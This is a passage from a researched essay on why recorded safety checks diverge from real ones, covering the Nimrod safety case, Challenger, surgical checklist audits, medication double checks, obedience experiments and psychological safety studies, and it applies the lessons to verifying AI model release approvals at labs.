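On paper, three organisations had looked at the Nimrod's safety, but two of them had relied on the first. Anyone at QinetiQ could have done better in minutes by checking five hazard entries at random. If 40% of hazards are open, a sample of five has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of including at least one open hazard. Asking BAE how many hazards remained open would have been even quicker, but it would have depended on an honest answer.

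Reading the reports wouldn't have caught every mistake, because some of the closed questions had wrong answers. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* notes that the Nimrod safety case put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling at once in a million flying hours. The fleet had about 30 such leaks in 1988. Taken at face value, the estimate would predict that many leaks only if more than 3,000 Nimrods had flown nonstop all year. Mechanics at the Nimrod's base in Scotland could have pointed out the discrepancy, but hardly anyone there knew that the safety case existed.

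Haddon-Cave thought the deeper reason for all this was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. If everybody already believes an aircraft is safe, its safety case is just paperwork, and reading it seems a waste of time. The leaks had also come to be seen as normal, and he applied Vaughan's phrase to them. There was also pressure to save money, as the organisation that supported the aircraft had to cut its costs by 20% in five years. *The Nimrod Review* cites an internal report from 1998 that had already warned about low staffing and declining experience.

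In a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, BAE apologised unreservedly and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures. Accepting this responsibility was not an admission that its staff set out to mislead anyone. QinetiQ first responded that it wanted time to digest the report and would try to learn from it, according to the same organisation's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

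Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's response to the *Nimrod Review* and said it had accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations. The most important was to create an independent authority for the safety of military aircraft. Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that their writers would look for dangers instead of collecting reasons to think the aircraft safe. He wanted them to be short and written with help from the people who fly and repair the aircraft.

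Not all of this has worked. The new authority's own audits found that people still understood safety cases poorly, and that the documents were too often collections of evidence with no argument connecting it. Haddon-Cave's complaints were not new in 2009. In 2001, the year BAE began work on the Nimrod safety case, a public inquiry into a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London heard that auditors of railway safety cases were following paper trails without checking what was happening in practice.

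### The limits of accident inquiries

Accident investigators and their witnesses already know the outcome. Lucas and Thomas told the Rogers Commission that they would have objected to the launch if they had known what Thiokol's engineers thought. They probably believed it, but they said so after seven people had died, when any other answer would have been hard to give. If they had been included in the discussion the night before the launch, they would have heard an uncertain argument from engineers who couldn't quantify their fears, and confident replies from Mulloy and Hardy. The commission called it highly unlikely that fully informed managers would have launched, which may be right but can't be tested.

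Hindsight also makes warnings stand out. A manager in 1985 faced concerns about many parts of the shuttle, and the O-rings became the obvious one only after they failed. People usually apply the label "normalization of deviance" after an accident. Engineers who run complicated machines constantly see things the designers didn't expect, and most of the time they are right to study them, accept them and carry on.

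The strongest findings rest on what people wrote or said before the accident. On the evening of 27 January, Lund recommended against launching. BAE still had open hazards in 2004, and a reviewer should have asked about them whether or not a crash followed. Claims about motive, including Haddon-Cave's finding that BAE deliberately kept quiet, are weaker because they depend on working out years later what somebody was thinking.

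Even the physical cause of an accident can remain partly uncertain. Most of XV230's wreckage disappeared before anyone could study it. The air force's board of inquiry considered both an overflow during refuelling and a leaking coupling as the source of the fuel, and Haddon-Cave thought the overflow more likely. BAE said nobody would ever finally determine the cause. But Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the hot pipe started the fire, so the criticism of the safety case doesn't depend on where the fuel came from.

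An inquiry's funding can also raise doubts about its independence. Haddon-Cave's inquiry had no statutory powers, worked in Ministry of Defence offices and borrowed some of the ministry's staff. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, thought the inquiry's conclusions, and the fact that it named the people at fault, left no doubt about its independence.

A more serious problem is that inquiries study only the reviews that ended in disaster. In a 2013 speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave listed twelve parallels, which he found uncanny, between the organisations behind Nimrod and Columbia. They included staff cuts, constant reorganisation, a "can do" attitude and too much faith in PowerPoint. But many organisations that cut staff and rely too heavily on PowerPoint have never lost an aircraft, and no inquiry has examined them.

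The same goes for overruling engineers. Suppose managers overrule a worried engineer before 20 of 100 launches, and two launches end in disaster, one of them after an overruling. The risk is then 5% with an overruling (1 in 20) and 1.25% without (1 in 80), so overruling is a bad sign, even though 19 of the 20 launches after an overruling end without disaster. If managers had overruled an engineer before 80 of the launches, the figures would be reversed and overruling would look like a good sign. An inquiry into the disaster that followed an overruling would read the same in both cases. Boisjoly said that managers at many companies he had worked for overruled their engineers from time to time.

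Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the Columbia board, held up his inch-thick report and said that one about all the good things NASA does would be thicker, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. He was being polite to NASA's staff, but the thicker report would also have been useful. NASA could have learned from it how often its managers were right to turn down an engineer's request or waive a constraint. A commission examining the booster reviews in December 1985 would have found a series of waived constraints and safe landings, and Mulloy could have cited the landings as proof of his good judgment.

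## Hospital studies: recorded checks against observed checks

Hospitals are a good place to find out how often people sign off safety checks they did not do. Researchers can watch or film checks in an operating theatre, then compare what staff did with what they wrote down. Accident inquiries work backwards from a disaster, whereas these studies cover ordinary checks, most of which end well.

### A checklist with three pauses

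The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. It has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud during three pauses.

The first pause comes before the anaesthetic. At least a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, the operation, its site on the body, and the patient's consent. They also ask about allergies and breathing problems, prepare for heavy bleeding if they expect it, and check that the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood, is working.

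Just before the first cut, the whole team stops for what the WHO calls a time-out. Everyone gives their name and role. They confirm the patient and the operation again, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each raise any concerns. The team also confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour and that the right scans are on display. In the final pause, before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that no needles, sponges or instruments are missing and that any specimen is correctly labelled. The team then discusses the patient's recovery.

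In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to New Delhi and Ifakara in rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% of patients (about 56) to 0.8% (about 32). The share of patients with a major complication fell from 11% to 7%.

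Haynes and colleagues also tracked six basic steps, such as counting sponges and giving antibiotics on time. Teams did all six for 34% of patients before their hospitals introduced the checklist and 57% after. Even with a local investigator leading the project and a full-time data collector at each hospital, teams missed at least one step for more than four patients in ten.

The figures for individual hospitals make it hard to say why patients did better. At one hospital in a poorer country, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. Better use of antibiotics could plausibly explain this, since the share of patients who got them properly rose from 30% to 96% and wound infections became much rarer. But at one hospital in a rich country, teams did all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, and complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%.

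Perhaps the pauses improved teamwork in ways the six steps didn't capture. Staff may also have been more careful because they knew researchers were counting complications (the Hawthorne effect). The improvement didn't depend on whether a data collector was in the room, but staff knew about the study either way. Because the researchers compared each hospital only with its own past, they couldn't rule out that some other change had caused the improvement.

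### Near-perfect reports and little change in Ontario

Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist quickly. From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared surgery in the three months before each hospital adopted one with surgery in three months after, covering 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations.

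Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Complications in children's operations in Ontario did not improve either, at 4.08% before and 4.12% after.

Yet the hospitals together reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. A coordinator at each hospital, often an operating-theatre nurse, typically decided whether a team had completed it.

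The checklist may have little effect. Urbach and colleagues pointed out that when thousands of hospitals adopt something, some will improve by chance, and those are the most likely to publish. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist, and three had significantly more. A paper about any one of the six would have made the checklist look effective.

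Staff may instead have reported checks they hadn't done. Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, thought so, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. Compared with the period before, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients whose checklist was complete, and no lower for the others. Urbach and colleagues thought that selection probably explained much of why patients without a completed checklist did worse. For example, a team trying to stop a haemorrhage has both a sicker patient and less time for a checklist.

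The study may also have missed a real but modest benefit. Its results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. That range excludes the rough halving that Haynes and colleagues found. But the best estimate is a 9% fall, and if the drop in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it meant about 60 fewer deaths in three months. Ontario's patients also had less to gain because their risk of death was already low. About 60% went home the same day, and a fifth were having eye surgery. Even in the original trial, the fall in the death rate at the four rich-country hospitals, from 0.9% to 0.6%, could have been due to chance.

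All three explanations are probably partly right. Critics also blamed a lack of proper training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals said they had used a special programme or teaching. Ontario's experience is good evidence that requiring a checklist and collecting reports about it won't halve deaths. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when teams carry out the checklist, because the researchers had only the hospitals' own reports of how often teams did so.

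### What observers saw

Shauna Levy and colleagues directly observed how staff at a children's hospital used a surgical checklist. The researchers found that staff often skipped individual items, and they blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist, according to PSNet's *Implementing a surgical checklist* (2012), an entry in a US government collection of patient safety research.

For *Compliance with the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, Rydenfält, Johansson and colleagues (2013) filmed 24 operations at a Swedish county hospital. Teams most often confirmed the patient's identity, the type of operation and the antibiotics. They least often confirmed the incision site, heard from the nurses or went over the scans, and they introduced themselves in only half of the operations. Rydenfält and colleagues suggest that staff keep the items they think matter and drop the rest. That would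 explain the missed introductions, but it is harder to see why teams would skip confirming the incision site.

Other observers have reported very different figures. PSNet summarises a 2016 study in which trained observers found that teams used the checklist as intended in only 3% of cases. That is a demanding standard. Observers in American hospitals have found that teams did at least 80% of the items in about half of operations. At another large hospital, teams held the time-out and the final pause 99% of the time, but they confirmed every item with a colleague in only 13% of time-outs and 3% of final pauses.

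The same team could therefore score 99% if the observer checks whether the pause took place, 80% if the observer counts the items people mentioned, and 3% if the observer checks whether a colleague confirmed every item. Hospitals that report compliance usually use the first of these measures, which is the easiest. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* reviews 13 studies of compliance and finds that teams started the checklist more than 90% of the time but did the final pause less than half the time.

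Hospitals in Colorado reported that using a surgical safety checklist was standard practice, but a statewide survey suggested that they used it inconsistently. To check, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) collected 854 direct observations from ten hospitals for *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*. They found that compliance fell short and varied between surgical specialties.

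Observers can also be wrong. In *Methodology and bias in assessing compliance with a surgical safety checklist*, medical students and nurses observing time-outs gave significantly different results on 10 of the 11 items. Nurses may be too lenient when assessing other nurses, and students may not recognise a check when experienced staff do it in a few words.

### One hospital's records against its own video

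Most of these studies don't compare what was recorded with what happened in the same operations. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital in 2021. Three researchers watched video from the operating theatre's recording system, called the OR Black Box, and noted which of the 28 items on the hospital's version of the checklist somebody said aloud at the right time. They then looked up which items a nurse had ticked in the patient's electronic record.

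According to the records, teams completed an average of 89% of the items, but on video they completed 47%. Nearly half of the ticks therefore had no matching check on the video.

The gap varied enormously between items:

| Item | Ticked in the record | Done on video |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, before the first cut | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Surgeon's review of critical steps | 41 of 45 | 31 of 45 |
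| Whether the patient needs antibiotics | 31 of 45 | 5 of 45 |
| Risk of heavy bleeding | 31 of 45 | 2 of 45 |
| Team introductions | 43 of 45 | 3 of 45 |

The nurse ticked the item for team introductions in all three operations where the team introduced themselves, and in 40 of the 42 where they didn't. A tick was therefore only 1.05 times as likely when the introductions happened as when they didn't, so a reader learns almost nothing from it. A manager who says "approved" for half of all unapproved models gives better evidence than that.

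The comparison is a little unfair to the staff. They had connected the pulse oximeter and checked the anaesthetic machine, but they rarely said so aloud, and the researchers counted only what they heard. The staff counted the sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but often before the final pause. They usually discussed the patient's position early too, if they discussed it at all. Full credit for all four items would raise the observed average by about 13 percentage points, to roughly 60%. Some other checks may have taken place before the patient entered the room. But these allowances seem unlikely to close the whole gap, and they don't account for missed introductions, which have to be made aloud.

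Some of the early and silent checks also lost part of their purpose. A sponge count done well before the surgeon closes the wound doesn't show that no sponges are left inside. If the anaesthetist checks the machine without telling anyone, the check protects the patient just as well, but the nurse who ticks the box has to guess whether it was done.

Nurses recorded a final pause in 42 operations, but the video showed one in only 36, so at least six of the recorded pauses either never happened or took place outside the period the researchers allowed. The time-outs did take place, but half of them lasted 42 seconds or less, with eight items to check.

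In 14 of the operations, the nurse left most of the anaesthetic team's first-pause items blank. In the other 31, the nurse ticked nearly everything. This is probably because some nurses ticked only what they had witnessed while others assumed that the anaesthetists had done their part, rather than because the teams behaved so differently. If so, the nurses whose records looked worst were the most honest, and a manager who demanded complete forms would have made the records less accurate. Software that lets users continue only after somebody has ticked every box would have the same effect.

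Forty-five operations in one room can't show how misleading records are elsewhere. But a summary in Periop Leader of a study of 591 operations suggests a similar problem. The researchers measured both whether staff went through the checklist items and whether they did so purposefully. Staff went through about 96% of the items whether or not equipment trouble or something else later delayed the operation, so that rate didn't predict delays. They purposefully completed slightly more of the items in operations without delays (80.5%) than in those with them (77.1%).

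### When the second checker already knows the answer

Hospitals also rely heavily on double checks of medicines, in which a second nurse has to agree before the first gives the dose. A large children's hospital in Sydney required these checks to be independent. Its policy barred nurses from sharing any details of the medicine before or during the check, and included a flow chart of who should do what.

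In 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of them, or 1%. Another 3,296 got what researchers call a primed check, in which the first nurse told the second something she was supposed to find out for herself, such as the name of the drug. An audit that recorded only whether two nurses took part would have put compliance at 93.5%.

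The primed checks don't seem to have helped. A reviewer who didn't know which doses a second nurse had checked compared each dose with the child's chart and found 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses, against 71 per 100 of the others. The researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except mistakes of timing. Only 231 doses lacked a full double check, so the comparison is imprecise. After adjusting for differences between nurses and patients, the researchers couldn't exclude a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, which came to about 133 hours of nursing a day across the hospital.

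Double-checking was associated with fewer errors when it was optional. Nurses double-checked about a quarter of the 1,577 doses for which the policy didn't require it. They made 29 errors per 100 of these doses, compared with 37 per 100 of those they checked alone. Nearly all of these double-checks were primed too, so priming doesn't make a second check useless. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for one, perhaps because they were unsure of the dose. A colleague who knows the nurse is unsure has more reason to check carefully than one who is signing as a matter of routine. The nurses who asked may also have been more careful themselves.

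The Sydney observers saw too few independent checks to judge whether such checks work. Researchers tested this in a simulation with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, planting errors in the medicines. Nurses working alone caught 66% of the errors, and pairs checking independently caught 78%. If each member of a pair had been as careful as a nurse working alone, and their mistakes had been unrelated, the pair would have caught about 89%. The second nurse therefore provided only about half the benefit expected under those assumptions.

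Independent checking raised detection from 63% to 83% among experienced nurses, but it didn't help nurses with less than five years' experience, who caught 73% of errors alone and 67% in pairs. In Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, the researchers point to social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers, apparently because they relaxed when they knew a colleague would check afterwards.

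*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviews 13 studies and finds too little evidence to say that double checks reduce errors. Only three of the studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026) report in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* that double checking is still widespread in England, even though regulators require it only for intravenous drugs and medicines that need complex calculations.

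Researchers also followed 4,417 children for 40 months after compulsory double checks for high-risk medicines ended. According to Hospital + Healthcare, errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase. If most of the checks were like those in Sydney, removing them would have taken away little protection.

### What improved real performance

One children's hospital raised adherence to its surgical checklist from 30% to 96% of operations in two years, according to Rogers, Kao and colleagues, including Levy (2014), in *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist*. The hospital had originally expected surgeons to run the checklist but had never spelled out their role, according to ECRI (2014), a patient safety organisation. To raise adherence, it asked staff to help adapt the checklist to their own work, clarified what each item meant, and standardised how teams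 went through it. Because it changed several things at once, nobody can tell which mattered most.

Staff in Copenhagen were also unsure who was in charge. Nurses began the first pause in about half the operations, and anaesthetists, nurse anaesthetists or surgeons began it in the rest. The gynaecologists took part in that pause in only two of the 45 cases. The checklist was visible only on the computer screen where the nurse ticked the items, so most people worked from memory.

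Leadership seems to help. In the study that found perfect use in only 3% of cases, teams completed more of the checklist when the surgeon believed in it, and when leadership and communication were good. This doesn't prove that persuading a sceptical surgeon would change much, because well-run teams may do everything better. But a nurse will find it hard to insist on a pause if the surgeon is already starting the operation.

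Nurses also skip double checks because of practical obstacles. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons. More training won't help when no second nurse is available. The paper also reports that nurses skip the check because they don't think it is necessary.

The largest improvement came from watching people and telling them the results. *Evolution of the digital operating room* describes a hospital project in which remote auditors used video to see whether staff cleaned their hands. The hand-cleaning rate rose from 10% to 81.6% after the project began, and the improvement lasted through 75 weeks of feedback. Auditors later used a similar method for the surgical checklist, with a display board and text messages telling teams which parts they had completed.

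Hand cleaning is easy to check because a camera can show whether somebody did it. A camera can also record a surgeon asking about allergies, but not whether anybody thought about the answer. Staff may also accept such monitoring only on certain terms. In Copenhagen, the hospital switched the recorder off unless everyone consented. *The OR black box in urology*, a survey of patients' views, notes that routine surgery still largely lacks systematic monitoring of what happens during operations.

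### From operating theatres to model releases

AI labs should expect their own records to have some of the same faults. A release form with every box marked "complete" is weak evidence if the person filling it in didn't see the work, or can't proceed without ticking everything. A lab could find out how weak by doing what the Copenhagen researchers did. It could pick some past releases, list the tests marked complete on their forms, and look for the test logs. This would be easier than in surgery, because a test on a model normally leaves a computer record, whereas a conversation over a patient doesn't.

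Measuring how often whole reviews fail would be much harder. Surgeons do similar operations every day, and the Copenhagen team gathered its 45 cases in about two months. A lab might release ten major models in a year, each different from the last. If observers sat in on all ten reviews and found nothing wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate ten good reviews in a row would occur about one time in 20. The lab would learn more from observing small checks that staff repeat hundreds of times, such as confirming that the model version they tested is the one they are about to release.

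Hospitals also learn within weeks whether a patient has died or has an infection, but Urbach and colleagues couldn't settle whether the checklist saves lives. AI labs have no comparable measure, because a skipped review usually causes no visible harm.

The biggest difference is who misleads whom. The nurse who ticks "team introductions" probably has nothing to gain beyond finishing the form. She isn't trying to deceive her colleagues, who know whether they introduced themselves, and her tick misleads only people who read the record later. A leader who falsely tells an engineer that the safety group approved a model misleads the person who has to act on that claim, and may badly want her to believe it. Shorter forms and clearer roles can reduce careless ticking, but they won't stop someone who wants to misreport an approval. Filming the safety group's meetings wouldn't help either if the engineer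 never sees the film.

The Sydney observations suggest that her question to the safety group shouldn't contain the answer she expects. If she asks, "You approved this one, didn't you?", that is a primed check, and a busy reviewer may say yes without looking. She could instead ask, "What did you decide about this model, and which version did you look at?", which is harder to answer from habit.

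## Surveys and experiments on speaking up to a superior

An engineer can confirm an approval only if she is willing to question her manager. Mira Murati checked Altman's claim with the general counsel, but she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, and most employees have less standing and more to lose. Researchers have studied speaking up to a superior mostly in hospitals, where nurses and junior doctors take instructions from senior doctors and a wrong instruction can kill a patient. Some researchers staged a wrong order and watched who obeyed. Others asked people how safe they felt speaking up and compared the answers with what their teams did.

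### Nurses and an order by telephone

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes an experiment, published by Charles Hofling and his colleagues in 1966, in which a man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty. He told each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten, though the label gave 10 mg as the maximum daily dose. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation form when he arrived, in about ten minutes.

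None of the nurses had met Dr Smith. The hospital's rules forbade giving medicine ordered by phone, and Astroten wasn't on the ward's list of authorised drugs. Even so, 21 of the 22 nurses set out to give the double dose. Only one nurse asked who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward. The pills were sugar, and a hidden observer stopped the nurses before any patient took one.

Dr Smith promised a signature later, without saying that anyone had already approved the drug, and the nurses accepted the promise. The equivalent in an AI lab would be "the safety group is sending the paperwork this afternoon". An engineer can't check that by looking for a record of the approval, because none is supposed to exist yet.

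Interviewers spoke to the nurses within about 30 minutes. About half of those who had obeyed hadn't noticed that the dose was too high. The rest had noticed but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. Encouraging people to speak up can help only those who notice something wrong. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused. Because everyone broke the rule against telephoned orders, such an order no longer seemed suspicious.

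In 1977 Rank and Jacobson ran a similar experiment with 18 nurses. The caller used the name of a real doctor the nurses knew of, the drug was Valium, which they also knew, and they were free to talk to colleagues. Only two of the 18 prepared to give the overdose. With so few nurses, the true rate could be as high as about a third, but that is still far below what Hofling found.

Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, so nobody can tell which mattered. The familiar drug probably did, because a nurse who knows the usual dose of Valium is more likely to spot an unusual one. Being able to consult colleagues may also have helped, since it let nurses test their doubts without confronting the doctor. If so, an engineer will do better when she knows what a normal exemption looks like and can ask someone other than her manager.

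By promising to sign the form, Dr Smith also took responsibility for the dose, which may have made it easier for the nurses to obey. An executive who tells an engineer "I'll take responsibility for this one" might have the same effect. But as Simply Psychology points out, nobody asked Hofling's nurses about responsibility, so this explanation is a guess.

### What people say they would do

Hofling's team also described the telephone call to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital and asked how they would respond. Thirty-one said they would refuse. This group was mostly students, included none of the 22 who got the call, and had no impatient doctor on the line, so the comparison can't show exactly how far people overestimate themselves.

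In 2025, Mazzocco and colleagues asked 414 adults to predict the results of Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiment, in which an experimenter told people to give a stranger what they thought were electric shocks. The adults expected much less obedience than Milgram had found, and even less from themselves than from others. A lab that asks its engineers whether they would verify a suspicious approval should therefore expect nearly all of them to say yes, whatever they would actually do.

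### Simulated emergencies

Modern ethics committees would probably not allow Hofling's experiment without strict conditions, so researchers now mostly use simulations in which everyone knows that the patient isn't real. In 2020 Delaloye and colleagues had 48 hospital teams resuscitate a simulated child. An actor playing a senior doctor ordered the wrong heart drug, and 24 of the teams followed the order. Teams were more likely to follow it when their members challenged one another poorly and when the actor behaved more hierarchically.

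In another simulation, 59 students training as paramedics or respiratory therapists watched an actor posing as a senior anaesthetist fail repeatedly to get a breathing tube into a mannequin. According to Simply Psychology, 38 challenged him directly and 21 did not. *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* reports that the actors tended to be dismissive when they should have been authoritative, which may have made them easier to challenge than a forceful doctor would be.

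Rank can silence people even when they know it is pretend. For *Facing hierarchy*, researchers in Ottawa interviewed trainee doctors after a childbirth simulation in which their supervisor backed a wrong decision. A more senior trainee whom they knew played the supervisor. One interviewee still explained that the supervisor was "a staff" and that the interviewee was only "in a training program".

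Compliance therefore ranged from 11% to 95% depending on the situation, and a lab can't use any of these figures to estimate how many of its engineers would accept a false approval. The engineers may do worse than the nurses and students, who all had some evidence that the senior person was wrong, such as the label on the box or a tube that wouldn't go in. An engineer who hears "the safety group approved it" usually has no such evidence.

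### Why better-led hospital units reported more errors

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) reported that well-led hospital units recorded more medication errors than other units. Amy Edmondson had expected them to make fewer when she joined the study in the early 1990s.

Edmondson studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. Over six months, investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting each unit daily and collecting confidential reports from staff. The units' rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 detected errors per thousand patient-days. Edmondson separately surveyed the nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 of 289 replied. Units whose members rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors. The correlation was 0.74, where 0 means two measures are unrelated and 1 means they rise together perfectly.

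Edmondson's explanation was that good managers made people willing to report mistakes. Her best evidence comes from separating errors by how the investigators learned of them. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors found only because somebody volunteered them, but 0.31 for errors that also appeared in the charts, where they would show up whether or not staff were afraid. A second researcher, who hadn't seen the error counts or the survey, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. That ranking matched the order of the error rates except for one unit that was out of place.

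Having sicker patients does not seem to explain why the best-managed units recorded more mistakes. Sicker patients take more drugs, which gives staff more chances to make mistakes, but they should also have more bad drug reactions that involve no human error. Those reactions were unrelated to how staff rated their unit.

The evidence is thin. The correlation of 0.74 comes from only eight units, so the true value could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.95. Edmondson's direct measure of willingness to report had a correlation of 0.55 with detected errors, which could have been due to chance. She also acknowledged that nobody could separate the errors staff made from those somebody detected.

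According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, a nurse in one of the harsher units said that after a mistake she "was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." In the more open units, managers often wore scrubs like everyone else and talked about their own errors.

An AI lab that counts discovered false approvals could make the mistake Edmondson nearly made and assume that a higher count means more false approvals. Suppose one team receives ten false approvals in a year and catches eight, while another receives twenty and catches two. The first team's count is four times as high, though it received half as many. An executive who rewards low counts will reward the team that rarely checks, and its manager will learn not to look.

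### Psychological safety in work teams

Edmondson later used the term "psychological safety" for what she thought the open units had, a shared belief in a team that people can ask questions, object or admit mistakes without being punished. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) measured it by asking people at a furniture company how far they agreed with statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team". She got answers from 427 members of 51 teams, including sales, production and product development teams.

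Teams with more psychological safety reported more of what Edmondson called learning behaviour, which includes asking for help, seeking feedback and talking about errors. The correlation was 0.80, but this may be inflated, because the same people answered both sets of questions and someone who likes their team may rate it highly on everything. So Edmondson also had managers who received each team's work, but were outside the team, rate its learning. With their ratings, the correlation was 0.60, which is still strong.

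The managers' scores for a team's learning and for its performance correlated at 0.81, so many managers may have been giving one general impression twice. Edmondson noticed this and avoided analyses that depended on the managers telling the two apart.

In her interviews, someone on a struggling product team recalled colleagues who just wanted to carry out management's assignment without questioning it, because they "were worried about getting their hands slapped". People like that would be unlikely to ask the safety group whether management had really obtained its approval.

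Status affects who feels safe. Nembhard and Edmondson (2006), in *Making it safe*, surveyed 1,440 staff in 23 intensive care units for newborn babies in the United States and Canada. Doctors felt safer than nurses, who felt safer than respiratory therapists. One of the statements staff rated was that people in the unit "are comfortable checking with each other" about the right way to do something, which comes unusually close to direct confirmation.

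The gap between doctors and everyone else varied a lot from unit to unit, and was smaller where nurses and therapists said the doctors in charge asked for and valued their views. Nembhard and Edmondson argue that leaders need to do both, because an invitation to speak soon loses its effect if people who accept it get a bad response. The night before Challenger's last launch, Stanley Reinartz asked for objections only after his colleagues had spent the evening attacking the ones already raised, and nobody spoke up.

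Only 46% of the staff whom Nembhard and Edmondson invited completed the survey. The researchers worried that frightened staff had been less likely to reply, which would make a bad unit look better than it was. They also didn't test any way of training leaders, so the survey can't show that staff will give honest opinions to a cold doctor who learns to ask for them.

### What 136 samples add up to

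In 2017, Frazier and colleagues published a meta-analysis averaging the results of 136 independent samples. They corrected the averages for imprecise measurement in each survey.

The most relevant result here is the correlation between psychological safety and "voice", which means volunteering suggestions for improving how people work. It was 0.31, based on eight samples with 4,758 people. If both measures follow a bell curve and employees are split into a half that feels safer and a half that feels less safe, about 60% of the safer half will speak up more than the typical employee, compared with about 40% of the other half. So psychological safety goes with speaking up, but there are many exceptions in both halves.

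The correlation with learning behaviour was twice as high, at 0.62. Some of these averages depend heavily on who did the rating, however:

| Psychological safety compared with | Measured one way | Measured another way |
|---|---|---|
| Good relations with the leader (individuals) | 0.45, same person rated both | 0.29, different people |
| Good relations with the leader (teams) | 0.44, same people rated both | 0.15, different people |
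| Job performance (individuals) | 0.40, somebody's opinion | 0.07, objective measures |

The drop from 0.44 to 0.15 is a reason to be cautious about how much it helps when leaders invite input. Much of a good leader's apparent effect on a team may come from contented people praising both the leader and the team. The figure for objectively measured performance is close to zero, at 0.07. Unpublished studies also found a much weaker link with performance than published ones did (0.19 versus 0.54), which suggests that researchers and journals have favoured striking results.

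Frazier and colleagues also found that people who clearly understood their role felt safer. The correlation was 0.63, higher than for any kind of leadership they examined. It may be high partly because the same people answered both questions, but the link makes sense, since an engineer whose job description includes confirming approvals has less to explain when she does it.

*Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* found that all 217 studies it examined relied on self-reports, and none observed behaviour. "Voice" in these surveys also mostly means offering ideas. Proposing a better way to run tests is much less awkward than asking whether the boss's last statement was true, so the 0.31 figure may be a poor guide to how much psychological safety helps with checking a sign-off.

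### When a comfortable team breaks the rules

People who feel safe with one another can also suggest things they shouldn't. *Thick as Thieves* (Pearsall and Ellis, 2011) studied 126 teams that had a chance to cheat. According to Quartz's *Psychology can explain why wildly successful teams get tempted*, the teams were made up of management students who had worked together for months and had to mark a piece of their own coursework. Quartz reports that only the teams with psychological safety were willing to suggest cheating and then do it, because members trusted one another not to judge them or tell anyone.

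Teams also made fewer unethical decisions if they included people with a "formalistic" outlook, who think that rules bind whatever the consequences, and more if they had a more utilitarian outlook, which judges actions by their results.

Pearsall and Ellis measured how safe the teams felt rather than assigning it at random, so something else about the teams that felt safer may have led them to cheat. The British Psychological Society reports their warning that little was at stake in the coursework. Students who cheat don't risk releasing a dangerous model, which many engineers would be unwilling to do.

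A launch team could still be in the same position. Someone on a friendly team might say, "It's basically last month's model. Do we really have to bother the safety group?" The others might agree and later tell people that the model was exempt. Nobody on a tense team would dare to suggest this, so psychological safety would have made the false exemption claim more likely. It helps if at least one person present thinks the rule applies even when breaking it seems harmless.

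### Three dismissals at OpenAI

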